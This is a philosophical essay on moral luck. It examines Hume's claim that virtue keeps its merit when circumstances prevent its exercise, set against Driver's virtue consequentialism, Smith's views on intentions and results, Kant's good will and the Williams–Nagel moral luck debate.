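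Hume had already used a tree to discuss vice in *Of Morals*, the third book of the *Treatise*. He imagined an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills the parent tree. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to the victim, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty. Hume aimed the example at philosophers who held that reason discovers vice in the relations between things. On his own theory, the cases differ because people feel blame towards the child but not towards the sapling.

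That makes the limit to minds a fact about human feeling, with no deeper reason behind it. Some later theories that tie virtue to good effects lack even this explanation. Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), argued that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, a type of view philosophers call virtue consequentialism. Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, discusses Driver's example of a person who smells so good that tensions ease when they enter a room. Driver denied that the smell is a moral virtue, because only creatures with minds and characters have virtues. But the person with the pleasant smell has a mind and a character too. Hartman and Bronson, in *Consequentialism and Virtue*, object that Driver's reason does not rule out bodily traits, and they suspect that she excludes them only to fit common intuitions. Hume can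 exclude the smell more easily, because he set out to explain a feeling, and people do not feel about a smell what they feel about kindness.

### Fabius and Scipio change places

Hume's examples show how much a trait's effects depend on its owner's circumstances. Fabius and Scipio both commanded Roman armies in the war against Hannibal. Fabius was cautious and avoided battle while Hannibal was strong, whereas Scipio was bold and later took the war to Africa. Hume, following Machiavelli, remarked that each succeeded because the state of Roman affairs suited his temper, and that both would have failed if they had changed places. He called a man happy if his circumstances suit his temper, but "more excellent" if he can suit his temper to any circumstances.

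A few paragraphs later, Hume went further and wrote that customs alter the merit of qualities as well as their usefulness. A strong memory counted for a great deal in antiquity, when an ambitious man had to speak well in public and audiences would not tolerate rambling improvised speeches. It counts for less among people who write everything down. Bodily strength likewise lost merit as it became less important in war. Particular situations and accidents have "in some degree" the same influence, so a man whose talents suit his station will always get more esteem than one "whom fortune has misplaced".

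This seems to contradict the footnote, where Hume told people to set fortune aside. One could reconcile the two by saying that people feel less warmth for the misplaced man but judge him equally good. The word "esteemed" allows that reading, but Hume had just written that customs alter merit itself. In another note, Hume observed that people expect more good from someone in a higher station and blame his "inutility" when he disappoints them.

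Hume gave a better answer when he added that the private virtues, those useful mainly to their owner, are more arbitrary than the social ones. A fine memory is useful in some societies and nearly useless in others, while generosity is useful almost everywhere, because people run short of things almost everywhere. The prisoner's virtue therefore depends less on time and place than an orator's memory does. Her bad luck is also milder than Scipio's would have been, since the dungeon only stops her generosity from doing anything, while Scipio's boldness in Fabius's place might have destroyed a Roman army.

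Hume made justice depend on circumstances more openly than any other social virtue. He argued that if nature supplied everyone with everything, nobody would have thought of property, and justice would have no place among the virtues. The rules of justice also lapse in extreme want. Survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it, and people in a starving city may take food from a locked granary rather than die. A virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, may arm himself with any sword he can seize, because his regard for justice is no longer of use to himself or anyone else.

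That man's position is close to the prisoner's, and Hume still called him virtuous. Breaking into a granary during a famine does not show that a shopkeeper was never honest, and she will presumably pay for bread again when there is some to buy. But if every society had always been starving, justice would not be a virtue at all. Hume wrote that the "common situation of society" lies between the extremes, and that justice gets its merit from its usefulness there. On this evidence, he thought a person keeps a virtue that exceptional circumstances prevent her from exercising, but that the same trait would not be a virtue if everyone were always in those circumstances.

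### Averaging over situations

A small calculation makes the dependence easier to see. Suppose that caution in a general does 10 units of good in situation A, where the enemy is stronger, and 5 units of harm in situation B, where the enemy is already beaten and getting away. If generals meet A in a proportion *p* of cases and B in the rest, the tendency of caution is the weighted average

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

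With A 90% of the time, caution's tendency is 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. With A 20% of the time, it is 2 − 4 = −2. Caution changes from a merit to a fault when *p* drops below one third, although nothing in any general's mind has changed. If boldness has the opposite effects, −5 in A and 10 in B, its tendency is −3.5 in the first case and 7 in the second. Someone who is cautious in A and bold in B has a tendency of 10 whatever *p* is. That is a fair reason for Hume to have ranked such a person above both Fabius and Scipio.

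One bad result changes neither figure. A cautious general who runs into B once does 5 units of harm, but caution still averages 8.5 in a world where A is common. The snails in the orchard are a similar case. Someone still learning what caution does should treat the harm as evidence. Hume gave several cases in which people revised a verdict because they had learned more about usual effects. They praise giving money to beggars until they notice that it encourages idleness. The ancients admired the killing of tyrants, but experience showed that it makes other rulers more suspicious and cruel. So Brutus, whom Hume had ranked above the diligent servant in 1740, was a "very improper" model by 1751. People changed these verdicts because they had the wrong figures for A and B, not because someone had an unlucky day.

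The calculation also shows why the prisoner is an easier case than Scipio. Suppose generosity averages 8.5 among free people and 0 in a dungeon. If one person in a thousand is in a dungeon, the overall average is about 8.49. If half of humanity is, it is 4.25. Cruelty, which averages −8.5 among free people, shrinks towards zero in the same proportion. So dungeons can weaken a tendency but cannot make a good one bad, and generosity averages higher than cruelty as long as anyone is free to act. The prisoner's generosity scores 0 only if the average covers just her own life.

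### How wide a range to count

None of this determines which *p* is right. On Bohlin's reading of Hume in *Effects on the Mind as Objects of Reasoning* (2014), a trait's tendency to have certain effects is a matter of fact that people can discover by experience. But they can settle a moral dispute by argument only if they share a perspective, meaning a set of assumptions and a readiness to feel in certain ways. The numbers in the example are matters of fact, and so is the frequency of A in any particular war, but the choice of which wars to count seems to be part of the perspective. Two historians could agree on every figure and still rank Fabius and Scipio differently because one counts all wars and the other counts only Rome's.

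Judging a trait by its effects in the usual circumstances of human life fits Hume's text best, since he derived the merit of justice from the common situation of society. This standard also gives a generous prisoner the credit Hume wanted him to have, because most generous people are not in prison. Its weakness is that it groups together societies in which the same trait has quite different effects. An average over all of human history would give a Roman orator and a modern clerk the same credit for a good memory, but Hume plainly gave them different credit.

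Counting only the person's own society solves that problem but creates another, because a society has no fixed size. A prison with three hundred inmates has its own customs, and in some prisons an openly generous person mostly attracts people who take advantage of them. If such a prison counted as her society, a generous woman's character could become worse overnight just because she was arrested, a result Hume thought absurd.

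Counting every possible situation doesn't let us escape luck altogether. For each possible world in which generosity feeds the hungry, there is another in which a demon tortures everyone who accepts a loaf. There are infinitely many of both kinds, and mere possibility gives us no value for *p*. An average requires weights, and choosing weights that favour worlds like ours brings back the question of which circumstances matter.

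Hume's remarks on money suggest a more practical approach, which is to choose the range of circumstances according to the purpose of the judgment. Hume wrote that people value riches only for the comforts they can buy, since otherwise gold would be worth as much on a desert island as anywhere else. Yet in the *Treatise* he had said that love for a virtuous man follows him into a desert. The difference may lie in what the person judging wants to know. A castaway wants to know what his gold will buy him today, which is nothing, while a goldsmith assessing only the quality of the metal would give the same report on the island as in London. Similarly, a senate choosing a commander for one campaign should count the situations of that campaign, while a general judgment of character needs a much wider range because people in many different positions have to share it. Someone testing an AI model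 before its release also has to choose which circumstances to count. This approach does not produce a single correct range, but it does explain why a jailer who needs kitchen staff and a biographer may reasonably count different things when judging the same prisoner.

### Driver's actual world

According to Hartman, Driver calls a character trait a virtue if it systematically does more good than harm in the world as it actually is. This definition counts a trait's actual effects, in both the short and long term, and not the effects its owner expected. Driver adds up the effects of all instances of the trait, so one person's record does not decide whether it is a virtue. The prisoner's generosity has fed nobody, but it is still a virtue because generosity of that type regularly feeds people.

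Driver also allows that, within the actual world, a trait can be a virtue in one context and not in another. According to Hartman and Bronson, she holds that aggression may have been a virtue in ancient times but no longer is. She says that chastity was a virtue when unchaste women faced disaster, and stopped being one once contraception and paternity tests had removed most of the danger. For her, contexts are whatever divisions are useful to make. Her view is close to what Hume wrote about memory and muscular strength, and it has the same awkward consequences.

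Hartman's example is Jane Bennet, the sister in *Pride and Prejudice* who sees only the good in people. Driver counts this "blind charity" as a virtue in rural England, where it makes Jane pleasant to know, and as a vice in Nazi Germany, where it would keep her from noticing injustice. Hartman imagines Jane travelling from rural England to Nazi Germany. Because the trait is judged by its effects in everyone who has it, Jane's blind charity becomes a vice as soon as she arrives, before she has spoken to anybody. If her other traits change status too, she turns from a good person into a bad one by crossing a border, and her moral character could change every day as she travels.

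Luck also gets in when a whole world is lucky or unlucky. Hartman takes three cases from the philosopher Ben Bradley:

- A malicious man called Lucky is the only such person in his world. Birds fly into the path of his bullets and a cough interrupts his insults, so his malice never hurts anyone and is not a vice.
- In a very happy world nobody ever needs help, so generosity does no good there and is not a virtue.
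- Nobody has ever had a certain extreme form of benevolence, so it has produced nothing and cannot be a virtue either.

In the happy world, as in Hume's example of virtue in rags, good people have no chance to act on their virtue, but here the cause is comfort rather than a dungeon, and it affects everyone. Hume had described a similar world, in which nature supplied every want. He claimed that every social virtue except justice would increase tenfold there, but did not say what generous people would find to do.

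Hartman and Bronson report two replies by Driver to the charge of luck. The first is that a virtue has to produce good systematically, so a single fluke cannot make a trait a virtue. This handles the snails and the one unlucky battle well, but not Lucky, whose malice fails every time. The second is that luck is a "fact of life", in morality as elsewhere. Accepting luck in this way is consistent, but it gives up the claim that made virtue in rags interesting, that fortune does not affect merit at all.

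Hartman and Bronson cite experiments by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely (2013), who found that people without philosophical training, when deciding whether a trait was a virtue, cared more about whether it produced good than about the intentions behind it. This is some evidence that such people care about effects in roughly the way Driver needs. It helps her against philosophers who put virtue wholly in the will, but not much against Hume, because a follower of Hume also expects people to care about what a trait produces and disagrees with her only about which circumstances to count.

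### Worlds close to this one

A popular fix is to consider a slightly wider range of circumstances. In *Virtue Consequentialism*, Bradley (2005) argued that a trait's effects in circumstances that never came about can bear on whether it is actually a virtue. Hartman proposes counting a trait's effects in both the actual world and nearby possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone with only small changes. In most worlds close to Lucky's, the birds are elsewhere and his bullets hit people, so his malice is a vice after all. In most worlds close to the happy one, some people probably need help. The judgment of Jane Bennet's character also stays the same on the boat to Germany, because Hartman uses one range of worlds for everybody instead of separate contexts.

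Driver had considered and rejected this proposal. In her example, Sally's mother narrowly escaped death under a truck and went on to bring Sally up well. Sally's high spirits do good only because of that upbringing. In many nearby worlds the truck hits the mother and Sally's high spirits become disruptive, but it would be strange to call them a vice in our world for that reason. Hartman answers that the upbringing changed the trait itself, so the high spirits in the other worlds are a different disposition. That seems right, and Hume needed the same distinction, because a dungeon takes away a generous woman's opportunities, whereas a bad childhood might have kept her from becoming generous.

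Driver also argues that judgments of virtue serve a practical purpose, telling people whom they can rely on to do good, and that what happens in other worlds has little practical significance in this one. Hartman argues that this purpose counts against Driver's view, using the example of two racehorses, Thunder and Lightning, that have each won five races out of five. Lightning is the fastest horse in training, while Thunder is slow and won each time because the leaders tripped and fell. Anyone betting would still choose Lightning. Hartman concludes that the useful kind of reliability is a propensity to do well, which a lucky track record can misrepresent.

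The horses show that a record is only evidence, but they are less helpful for thinking about the prisoner. If Lightning's owner had locked her in a stable for life, nobody would bet on her in the next race, however fast she was. Someone who wants to know only where future good will come from has no more reason to rely on the prisoner than a bettor has to back Lightning. The prisoner's merit is of practical use for other questions, such as whom to release first or what sort of character parents should encourage in their children.

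Hartman follows Duncan Pritchard in calling an event lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide range of close ones. This creates another difficulty, because bad conditions that could not easily have been otherwise do not count as bad luck. Bradley's example, quoted by Hartman and Bronson, is Horribleland, where earthquakes, floods and monsters cause nearly constant suffering and even the best trait cannot produce more good than bad. By Driver's definition, everybody there is vicious, including a woman who spends her life protecting her neighbours.

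Bradley's solution is to treat a claim about virtue as an implicit comparison between traits. Suppose life in Horribleland has a value of −50 when people are indifferent to one another and −40 when they are compassionate. Compassion is a virtue there because it does 10 units better than indifference, even though the value stays below zero. Hume made the same sort of comparison when he asked why people call one peach tree better than another. But comparison is not enough by itself. If a tyrant imprisoned the entire human race, generosity and spite would both score 0, and we could rank them only by considering worlds where fewer people are imprisoned.

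Hartman and Bronson think the comparison is unnecessary. They count the prevention of suffering as a good effect, so on their view compassion in Horribleland does more good than harm on average. If it did more harm than good even when counted this way, they would accept that Horribleland has no virtues, because virtue requires somewhat favorable circumstances. Hume said much the same about justice in permanent famine, but this conclusion is harder to accept about compassion. Bradley's account avoids it as long as indifference and cruelty do even more harm than compassion, so his account seems the better of the two.

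No range of circumstances we might choose solves the problem of a trait that reliably does good for bad reasons. Driver invented a species called the Mutors, whose children live twice as long if someone beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old. A few Mutors have an intense desire to do this, purely because they enjoy it. The biology is stable, so the beatings also do good in nearby worlds, and both Driver's theory and Hartman's count the desire as a virtue. Hartman reports that Driver finds this counterintuitive. She explains the reaction by saying that cruel intentions in humans nearly always go with bad effects, and that we carry this expectation over to the Mutors. The expectation is very like one of Hume's general rules. *Aesop's Fox* describes a broader objection from critics, that Driver's account would turn pernicious traits into virtues if the world were different enough. Someone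 who counts only the usual circumstances of human life can reply that cruelty is a vice in those circumstances, and that nobody has had to form a settled feeling about Mutors.

### A power nobody uses

All these proposals assume that the prisoner has a generous disposition to assess, but Hume's theory of causes makes that hard to say. In the first book of the *Treatise*, Hume argued that nobody observes a power in an object. After people see one thing follow another often enough, their minds pass from the first to the idea of the second, and they mistake the feeling of this passage for a link between the things themselves. A cause is then just an object that comes before another and next to it, where everything resembling the first stands in the same relation to something resembling the second. If no effect follows, the word "power" has nothing to describe, and Hume concluded that the distinction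 between a power and its exercise is "without foundation".

*Hume's Uses of the Power/Exercise Distinction* (2016) points out that Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous", yet seems to need something like it in his account of the passions, to explain how people feel and act. Mattey explains Hume's solution in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. If I meet an armed enemy in the street but know that he is afraid of the law, I do not feel that I am in his power, because the magistrate restrains him as well as a chain would. If nothing restrains him, I am uneasy even when he ends up doing nothing. For Hume, what people call a power is the possibility or probability, judging from experience, that someone will act.

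Hume said that the essence of the power that riches give is "the probability of its exercise". A miser has plenty of money but will never spend it, so Hume said that he scarcely has this power. People respect him for his money only because they share, by sympathy, his own feeling that he could buy anything. By this standard the prisoner scarcely has the power to do good either, since there is no real chance that she will. This raises the question of whether she must also lose her generosity.

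The prisoner need not lose her generosity, but it is hard to say what she keeps. Chamberlain answers that she keeps whatever generous desires actually pass through her mind. That does not fit easily with a passage in which Hume described the principles behind virtuous actions as extending over a person's whole conduct. Another answer draws on Hume's attack on the idea of power, where he allowed that minds and bodies may contain unknown qualities and said it would matter little if people called them powers. A modern reader might think of the structure of the prisoner's brain. Such a quality would give her something lasting, but a spectator could not tell from an unknown quality alone that she is generous.

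It is more natural to say that she would probably help people if she were free. This gives her a disposition in Butler's sense, and it concerns how likely she would be to help if she were free, rather than how likely she is to exercise the disposition. But being free covers many situations. She would probably help if she were free and had money, and perhaps not if she were free and starving among ruffians. We therefore have to choose a range of situations to say what disposition she has, just as we did to say what its tendency is.

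Hume's definition of a cause lets him avoid talk of what would happen, because a statement about a cause is always partly about other things that resemble it. When a spectator says that the prisoner's generosity tends to do good, he can mean that states of mind like hers have regularly led to good when the people who had them were free. This is true, and it gives her no mysterious unused power. Driver's practice of counting every instance of a trait works in the same way. Hartman and Bronson report that when Onora O'Neill objected that traits typically do not cause behaviour, Driver required only that a trait make a difference to what happens, which is easier to defend. But Hume, like Driver, has to rely on the actual world. If nobody had ever been generous, there would be no regularity to appeal to, and Bradley's extreme benevolence would have no tendency that Hume could recognize.

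Hume's theory of causes also gives no special support to the separation of character from fortune. He rejected the distinction between a cause and an occasion, writing that an occasion is a real cause if it is regularly joined to the effect, and is nothing if it is not. By this test, the free woman's income and her neighbours' hunger are as much causes of the meals she provides as her generosity is. Her generosity is different because it belongs to her mind, and people feel esteem for minds but not for incomes.

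## Smith in 1759 and Kant in 1785 on intentions and results

Hume thought that people feel more warmly about the free woman than about the prisoner, but ignore fortune when they judge the two characters. His friend Smith held in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, published nineteen years after Hume's argument, that fortune also affects the judgment, and that this is good on the whole.

Smith started from a principle at least as strict as Hume's, that praise and blame for an action belong only to the intention behind it. He divided an action into the intention, the movement of the body and the consequences that follow. The movement cannot be what we praise or blame, because a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots another man both pull a trigger. The consequences are even less suitable, because they depend on fortune. Smith called this principle an "equitable maxim" and said that everybody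 accepts it in general terms. But in particular cases, the results sway people, and hardly anyone's feelings follow the maxim exactly. He called this gap an "irregularity of sentiment".

Russell (1999), in *Smith on Moral Sentiment and Moral Luck*, points out that the maxim requires us to judge people by their intentions but, unlike Thomas Nagel's later control principle, does not require us to consider whether they controlled how those intentions arose. Someone can therefore accept the maxim and still blame a cruel man whose upbringing made him cruel.

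### Why a failed attempt earns less

Smith used "merit" more narrowly than Hume, to mean deserving a reward, and "demerit" to mean deserving punishment. Gratitude is the feeling that makes people want to reward someone, and resentment is the feeling that makes them want to punish. An action therefore has merit if an impartial spectator, a bystander with no stake in the matter, would go along with the gratitude of the person it helped and would also approve of the motive for the action. Smith called this second judgment a judgment of propriety.

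To be a complete object of gratitude, something has to meet three conditions:

1. It has caused pleasure.
2. It can feel pleasure itself, so that a reward means something to it.
3. It caused the pleasure on purpose, and from a purpose we approve of.

Resentment has the same conditions, with pain in place of pleasure and disapproval in place of approval. A stone that someone trips over meets only the first, which is enough to make a child hit it. It would seem unnatural for a sailor who escaped a shipwreck on a plank to burn the plank as soon as he got ashore. An ox that gores a man meets the first two conditions, and people do punish the ox, though this satisfies them less than punishing a murderer would.

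The first condition matters most because pleasure and pain first set off gratitude and resentment. A friend who tries to help and fails has an admirable purpose but has caused no benefit, so part of what normally produces gratitude is missing. Someone who does great harm by accident has no bad purpose but has caused pain, so he still arouses some resentment and bears what Smith calls a "shadow of demerit".

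This does not mean that somebody must actually feel grateful. Smith observed that we resent a murder on behalf of the victim, who can no longer resent anything. His spectator would have more trouble feeling grateful to the prisoner on behalf of the people she would have fed, because they have received nothing, whereas the murdered man really was injured.

### The pistol, the stone and the general

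Smith compared a man who asks for a post on a friend's behalf and fails with one who asks and gets it. People like to say they are equally obliged to both. He thought we should not take this quite literally, and that we would find it hard to sympathize with anyone who really felt no more indebted to the man who succeeded. Generous people feel nearly the same toward both men, but even the best mind slightly prefers the successful friend.

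Failed crimes are also punished less than completed ones. If a man fires a pistol at his enemy and misses, Smith wrote, his real demerit is "undoubtedly the same" as if he had hit, yet hardly any country's laws would put him to death. A pickpocket caught with his hand in a neighbour's pocket faced only disgrace, but he could have been hanged if he had had time to take a handkerchief. Even the would-be criminal feels the difference. If an accident stops a man from committing a murder he had resolved on, he knows that his heart is as guilty as a murderer's, but he thanks Heaven for the accident all his life.

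Luck can also add to demerit. Suppose a man throws a large stone over a wall into a street without looking or giving warning. Smith thought he deserved some punishment even if it hit nobody, because he had shown contempt for other people's safety. If the stone killed someone, the old law of Scotland allowed a court to execute him. Smith thought this much too severe, but not entirely contrary to our natural feelings. Executing a man whose stone hurt nobody would shock everyone, though he would have been just as careless.

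Rosauro (2025), in *Adam Smith*, argues that in Smith's theory fortune affects only merit and demerit, not propriety. Another of Smith's examples makes this doubtful as a description of what people feel. A rider loses control of a frightened horse, which tramples somebody. Onlookers say he should never have ridden such an animal, although they would have called him timid if he had refused. The accident changes their opinion of his decision to ride, as well as of what he owes the victim. Rosauro may still be right about how Smith thought people ought to judge.

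Smith also considered people who never get to make an attempt, such as a general whom jealous ministers kept from winning a great victory. Even if everyone is convinced that he would have won, his merit still seems imperfect, to himself as well as to others. An architect's plan shows good judges as much genius as the finished building would, but it never arouses the same wonder. Hume had used a well-designed house to explain virtue in rags, and Smith used the same kind of object to draw attention to what is missing when it does no one any good.

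Smith's closest case to the prisoner is a man of the noblest feelings who has done nothing important because he never had the opportunity. Smith imagined people telling him, "We esteem you, and love you; but we owe you nothing." Much of the apparent disagreement with Hume disappears here, because Hume asked whether people esteem the prisoner, and Smith agreed that they do. Smith denied that she can demand a reward, but someone could accept both claims. The general's case is harder to reconcile with Hume, because Smith thought the victory would have added lustre to his character as well as to his record.

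### What the irregularity is good for

Smith thought that nature, or God, had planted the irregularity in people for their benefit. If bad intentions alone aroused full resentment, people would be as angry about a suspected wish as about a crime, and every court would become "a real inquisition". Even people who behaved carefully would not be safe, because a neighbour could still suspect them of wicked thoughts. People therefore punish only harmful actions and attempts at harm, and leave the rest to God.

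The irregularity also makes people exert themselves. Smith wrote that "Man was made for action" and should not think himself a friend of mankind just because he wishes everybody well. People hold back part of their applause until he has helped someone, which gives him a reason to try as hard as he can rather than stop at good intentions.

Smith thought the distress of people who do harm by accident was useful, because fear of ending up in their position makes others more careful. On his account, someone who kills a stranger without any negligence feels "piacular, though not guilty", meaning that he has something to atone for, and will support the dead man's family if they are poor. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, traces this feeling to ancient ideas of ritual pollution, by which people who touched a corpse had to purify themselves even if they touched it by accident.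 He takes that origin as a reason to distrust the feeling. It is a fair reason to doubt that the man has anything to atone for, but the feeling could still make people careful.

Crisp objects more generally that even if all these benefits are real, Smith has admitted that the feelings are unjust by the maxim, and he needs to explain why usefulness should outweigh justice. Crisp finds only an implicit argument, that God gave us these feelings and so they must accord with moral truth. Smith might have answered that this was not his question. In a note on punishment, he wrote that he was asking on what principles "so weak and imperfect a creature as man" approves of it, not on what principles a perfect being would. But he also called the arrangement wise, and that judgment needs a defense.

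### Russell's objections

Russell argues that people could have these benefits without the irregularity. To keep courts from punishing thoughts, we need to distinguish desires someone merely has from desires they act on, and that distinction does not depend on results. The man with the pistol acted on his desire when he fired, whether or not he hit anybody, so a court could punish him exactly as it would a murderer without punishing anyone for private thoughts.

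This seems right, and Smith's own text supports it. He thought that attempts to do evil deserved punishment and that attempted murder ought to be a capital crime in all countries, so he can hardly have believed that punishing failed attempts would lead to an inquisition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) notes that the Model Penal Code, an American model for criminal legislation, prescribes the same punishment for attempts as for completed crimes in at least some offences. Smith's good argument for not punishing people until they act gives no reason to delay punishment until the act has a result.

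Russell makes a similar reply about effort. We can withhold gratitude from people who never seriously tried, and punish every careless stone-thrower alike. Giving less credit to people who tried hard and failed does nothing to encourage them, and Smith himself called the habit of judging by the event "the great discouragement of virtue". The irregularity also lets criminals take advantage of leniency towards failed crimes, and leaves innocent people worrying that others will resent them for an accident.

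How good this reply is depends on whether anyone can see how hard a person tried. Suppose a careful attempt to help succeeds nine times in ten and costs the helper 3 units of trouble, while a half-hearted attempt succeeds five times in ten and costs 1. Gratitude is worth 10 units to the helper. These are the average gains under three ways of giving it:

| Who gets gratitude | Careful attempt | Half-hearted attempt |
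|---|---|---|
| Anyone who succeeds | 9 − 3 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Anyone who meant well | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Anyone who tried carefully | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Thanking everyone who meant well rewards laziness, as Smith feared. Thanking careful people, as Russell recommends, encourages care the most and is fairer to those who fail, but it requires observers who can tell a careful attempt from a half-hearted one. When they cannot, going by results is a reasonable substitute. That gives Smith part of what he wanted, but it does not cover the general or the prisoner, because Smith supposed that everyone was convinced of the general's ability and Hume supposed that we know the prisoner to be benevolent. If people still withhold some praise in those cases, they are following a useful habit where it has no use, as Hume's man in the iron cage does when he trembles.

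Russell also doubts that the irregularity is an unavoidable part of human nature. Smith admitted that a moment's reflection corrects our anger at a stone. He also wrote that "the more candid and humane part of mankind" try to see a person whose good plans failed as they would have if he had succeeded. If they can do this, the irregularity is avoidable. Russell adds that they would be working against a tendency Smith had just called useful.

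Russell misreads a remark by Smith that he uses as evidence. Smith said that barbarians take little interest in motives when an action has had no consequences, and he offered this to show that all nations, civilized or barbarous, are lenient toward failed crimes. Russell takes him to have said that barbarians punish people even when no harm has occurred, while civilized nations are more lenient, which would suggest that social practice shapes these feelings.

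The humane people are better evidence, but they refute only the claim that nobody can change these feelings at all. Smith said that such people "endeavour" to correct themselves, and he had already said that some small preference for success survives in the best minds. The corrections he described also only make people more generous. Humane people try to give full credit to someone who failed to do good, and to forgive someone who did harm by accident, but he did not describe them becoming angrier at someone who tried to do harm and failed. They can therefore correct themselves without exposing anybody to an inquisition, and without encouraging laziness as long as they give full credit only to people who really tried.

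### Where Smith and Hume part

Hume and Smith agreed that results affect people's feelings but should not, in principle, affect the verdict on a person's character. They disagreed about what happens when someone stops judging from a private position. Hume held that a spectator who takes up the general point of view and separates disposition from fortune will call the two women equally virtuous, even if the spectator still feels somewhat warmer toward the free one. For Smith, the impartial spectator still feels the irregularity "in some measure". Leaving fortune out also requires appealing to the equitable maxim, which feelings follow only partly.

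Smith had a good reason to treat correcting for fortune as a separate step from being impartial. Impartiality removes the influence of a spectator's own interests and friendships. But a stranger who hears about the two men asking for a post has no such interest to correct for, and he still thinks more warmly of the one who got it. Hume had modelled the correction for fortune on the correction for distance, and Smith's example shows that someone can correct perfectly for distance without correcting for fortune. They also disagreed about how hard it is to set fortune aside. Hume called it an easy effort of thought, while Smith said that humane people need their "whole generosity and greatness of mind" to do it. This is partly a question of fact, and psychologists have since tested it in experiments.

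Scholars disagree about how much authority the spectator's feeling has. According to Crisp, Hankins reads Smith as holding that merely causing harm can sometimes make a person blameworthy. Crisp replies that such blame can be appropriate only in the sense of useful, because Smith thought it "abundantly evident" that consequences cannot be a foundation for blame. Smith's remark about the real demerit of the man with the pistol supports Crisp's reading, which leaves Smith with an unbiased spectator who still feels something contrary to Smith's own principle.

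### Kant's jewel

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that results neither add to nor reduce the worth of a good will. He thought a good will was the only thing good without limitation. Courage and self-control are usually good, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will is good because of its willing alone. Even if bad luck, or the stinginess of a "stepmotherly nature", kept someone with a good will from achieving anything despite the greatest effort, that will would still "shine like a jewel for itself". Kant compared usefulness to the jewel's setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle and draws the attention of people who are not yet connoisseurs.

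This is very close to Hume's view of the virtuous person in a dungeon. Both philosophers thought that imprisonment does not reduce a good person's merit, and both expected most people to be more impressed when virtue does some good. Kant added that he meant the summoning of every means in the person's control, not "a mere wish." The prisoner has no means of feeding anyone, so she cannot show that she has more than a wish, but she can still be resolved to help as soon as she is able. Crisp notes that Kant's claim may apply only to the good will. If so, Kant's comparison with the jewel leaves open whether a bad will that fails, like that of the man with the pistol, is as bad as one that succeeds.

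Kant's reason for the verdict is quite different from Hume's. He argued that an action's moral worth depends on its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, and not on the hoped-for effect, because other causes could have produced the same effect, even the happiness of other people, without any rational will. A good harvest, for example, can feed a village as well as a generous neighbour can. For Hume, the prisoner's generosity pleases a spectator because generosity usually makes people happy. If it had never tended to help anyone, Hume would have had to explain the approval some other way.

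Hume and Kant also disagreed about what makes the prisoner admirable. Kant described people whose sympathetic temperament makes them delight in spreading joy. He called their conduct amiable and thought it deserved praise and encouragement, but he denied that it had true moral worth, because a kind inclination leads to the right action only by chance. He thought that if grief killed such a man's sympathy and he still helped people purely from duty, his action would have moral worth for the first time. If the prisoner is generous only because she has a warm heart, Kant would say that the dungeon has not reduced her moral worth, since her warmth never gave her any. Hume took nearly the opposite view in the *Treatise*, where he wrote that a person who finds that he lacks a kind feeling may act from duty to acquire it, or to hide the lack from himself.

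### Kindness that does harm

To decide whether Hume or Kant has the better reason, we need an example of a disposition that is well meant but regularly harmful. The usual example, the virtuous man in a dungeon, can't settle the question because his disposition is both well meant and beneficial. A better example could be a woman who takes over whatever the people she loves find difficult. She does her son's schoolwork, pays her brother's gambling debts and fetches everything for her elderly father until he can no longer manage the stairs. She gives up her evenings and savings to do it, but we can suppose that people like her generally leave their families less able to cope.

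Hume would have to call this disposition a fault because of its usual effects, as with gifts to beggars. It would still be a fault if a tyrant had locked her up at nineteen, before she had harmed anybody. If a good disposition keeps its merit when fortune stops it from doing good, then a bad one must keep its demerit when fortune stops it from doing harm.

Kant's verdict depends on why she helps. Help given only from fondness has no moral worth, however it turns out. If she acts from duty, she has to use every means in her control, which presumably includes finding out whether her help does any good. A woman who never asked would fall short of a good will, and Kant could criticize her too. But if she has asked, listened to advice and thought hard, and still gets it wrong because nature gave her poor judgment, her will has its full worth. Her poor judgment is an example of what Kant calls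 "stepmotherly nature" in the jewel passage.

Hume could not say this, because poor judgment belongs to her mind as much as her kindness does. He cannot separate it from her character as he can a virtuous man's imprisonment. She is like a house built without a roof, rather than a sound house with no one living in it. He could soften the verdict by describing her as having two qualities, a benevolence that is usually beneficial and a lack of discernment that is usually harmful. This fits the way people give such a woman partial credit by saying that she means well. Kant's verdict is more attractive if we are asking whether she deserves reproach, since she has done everything she could, but Hume's is more useful to a parent deciding whether to raise a child to be like her.

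Smith would expect people's feelings about her to change with her circumstances. He thought folly in a benefactor reduces gratitude, and gave the example of James I, who heaped gifts on his favourites and seems to have died without a friend. While she is free, people would also see a shadow of demerit in her because of her family's troubles. If she had gone to prison at nineteen, there would be no troubles to resent, and people would think of her more kindly, although she would deserve exactly the same by the equitable maxim.

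## The moral luck debate since 1976

Smith's maxim and Kant's jewel place a person's merit in the intention or the will, so bad results can't reduce it. In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel asked, in papers both called *Moral Luck*, whether anything can protect merit from luck. Moral luck occurs when something outside a person's control changes how much praise or blame the person deserves. Williams coined the phrase and expected it to sound like an oxymoron, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because many people think morality is by its nature immune to luck.

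### The lorry driver and the reckless drivers

Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears of it is sorry, but the driver also wishes he had acted differently, and he may want to do something for the child's family. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. He thought people would rightly try to console the driver, but would have doubts about one who took comfort too easily. Susan Wolf later described a "nameless virtue", a willingness to take more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than justice requires. If the driver has this virtue, his distress does him credit and does not show that he is guilty. Smith held a view close to this about people who do harm by accident.

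Nagel did not count a driver who hits a child through no fault of his own as a case of moral luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. If the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked, he would blame himself only slightly if no child ran into the road. If one did and he could not stop, he would blame himself for a death, although his negligence would be the same. Later writers mostly discuss two equally reckless drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian while the other finds the road empty. Most people blame the first driver more, although neither controlled where the pedestrian was.

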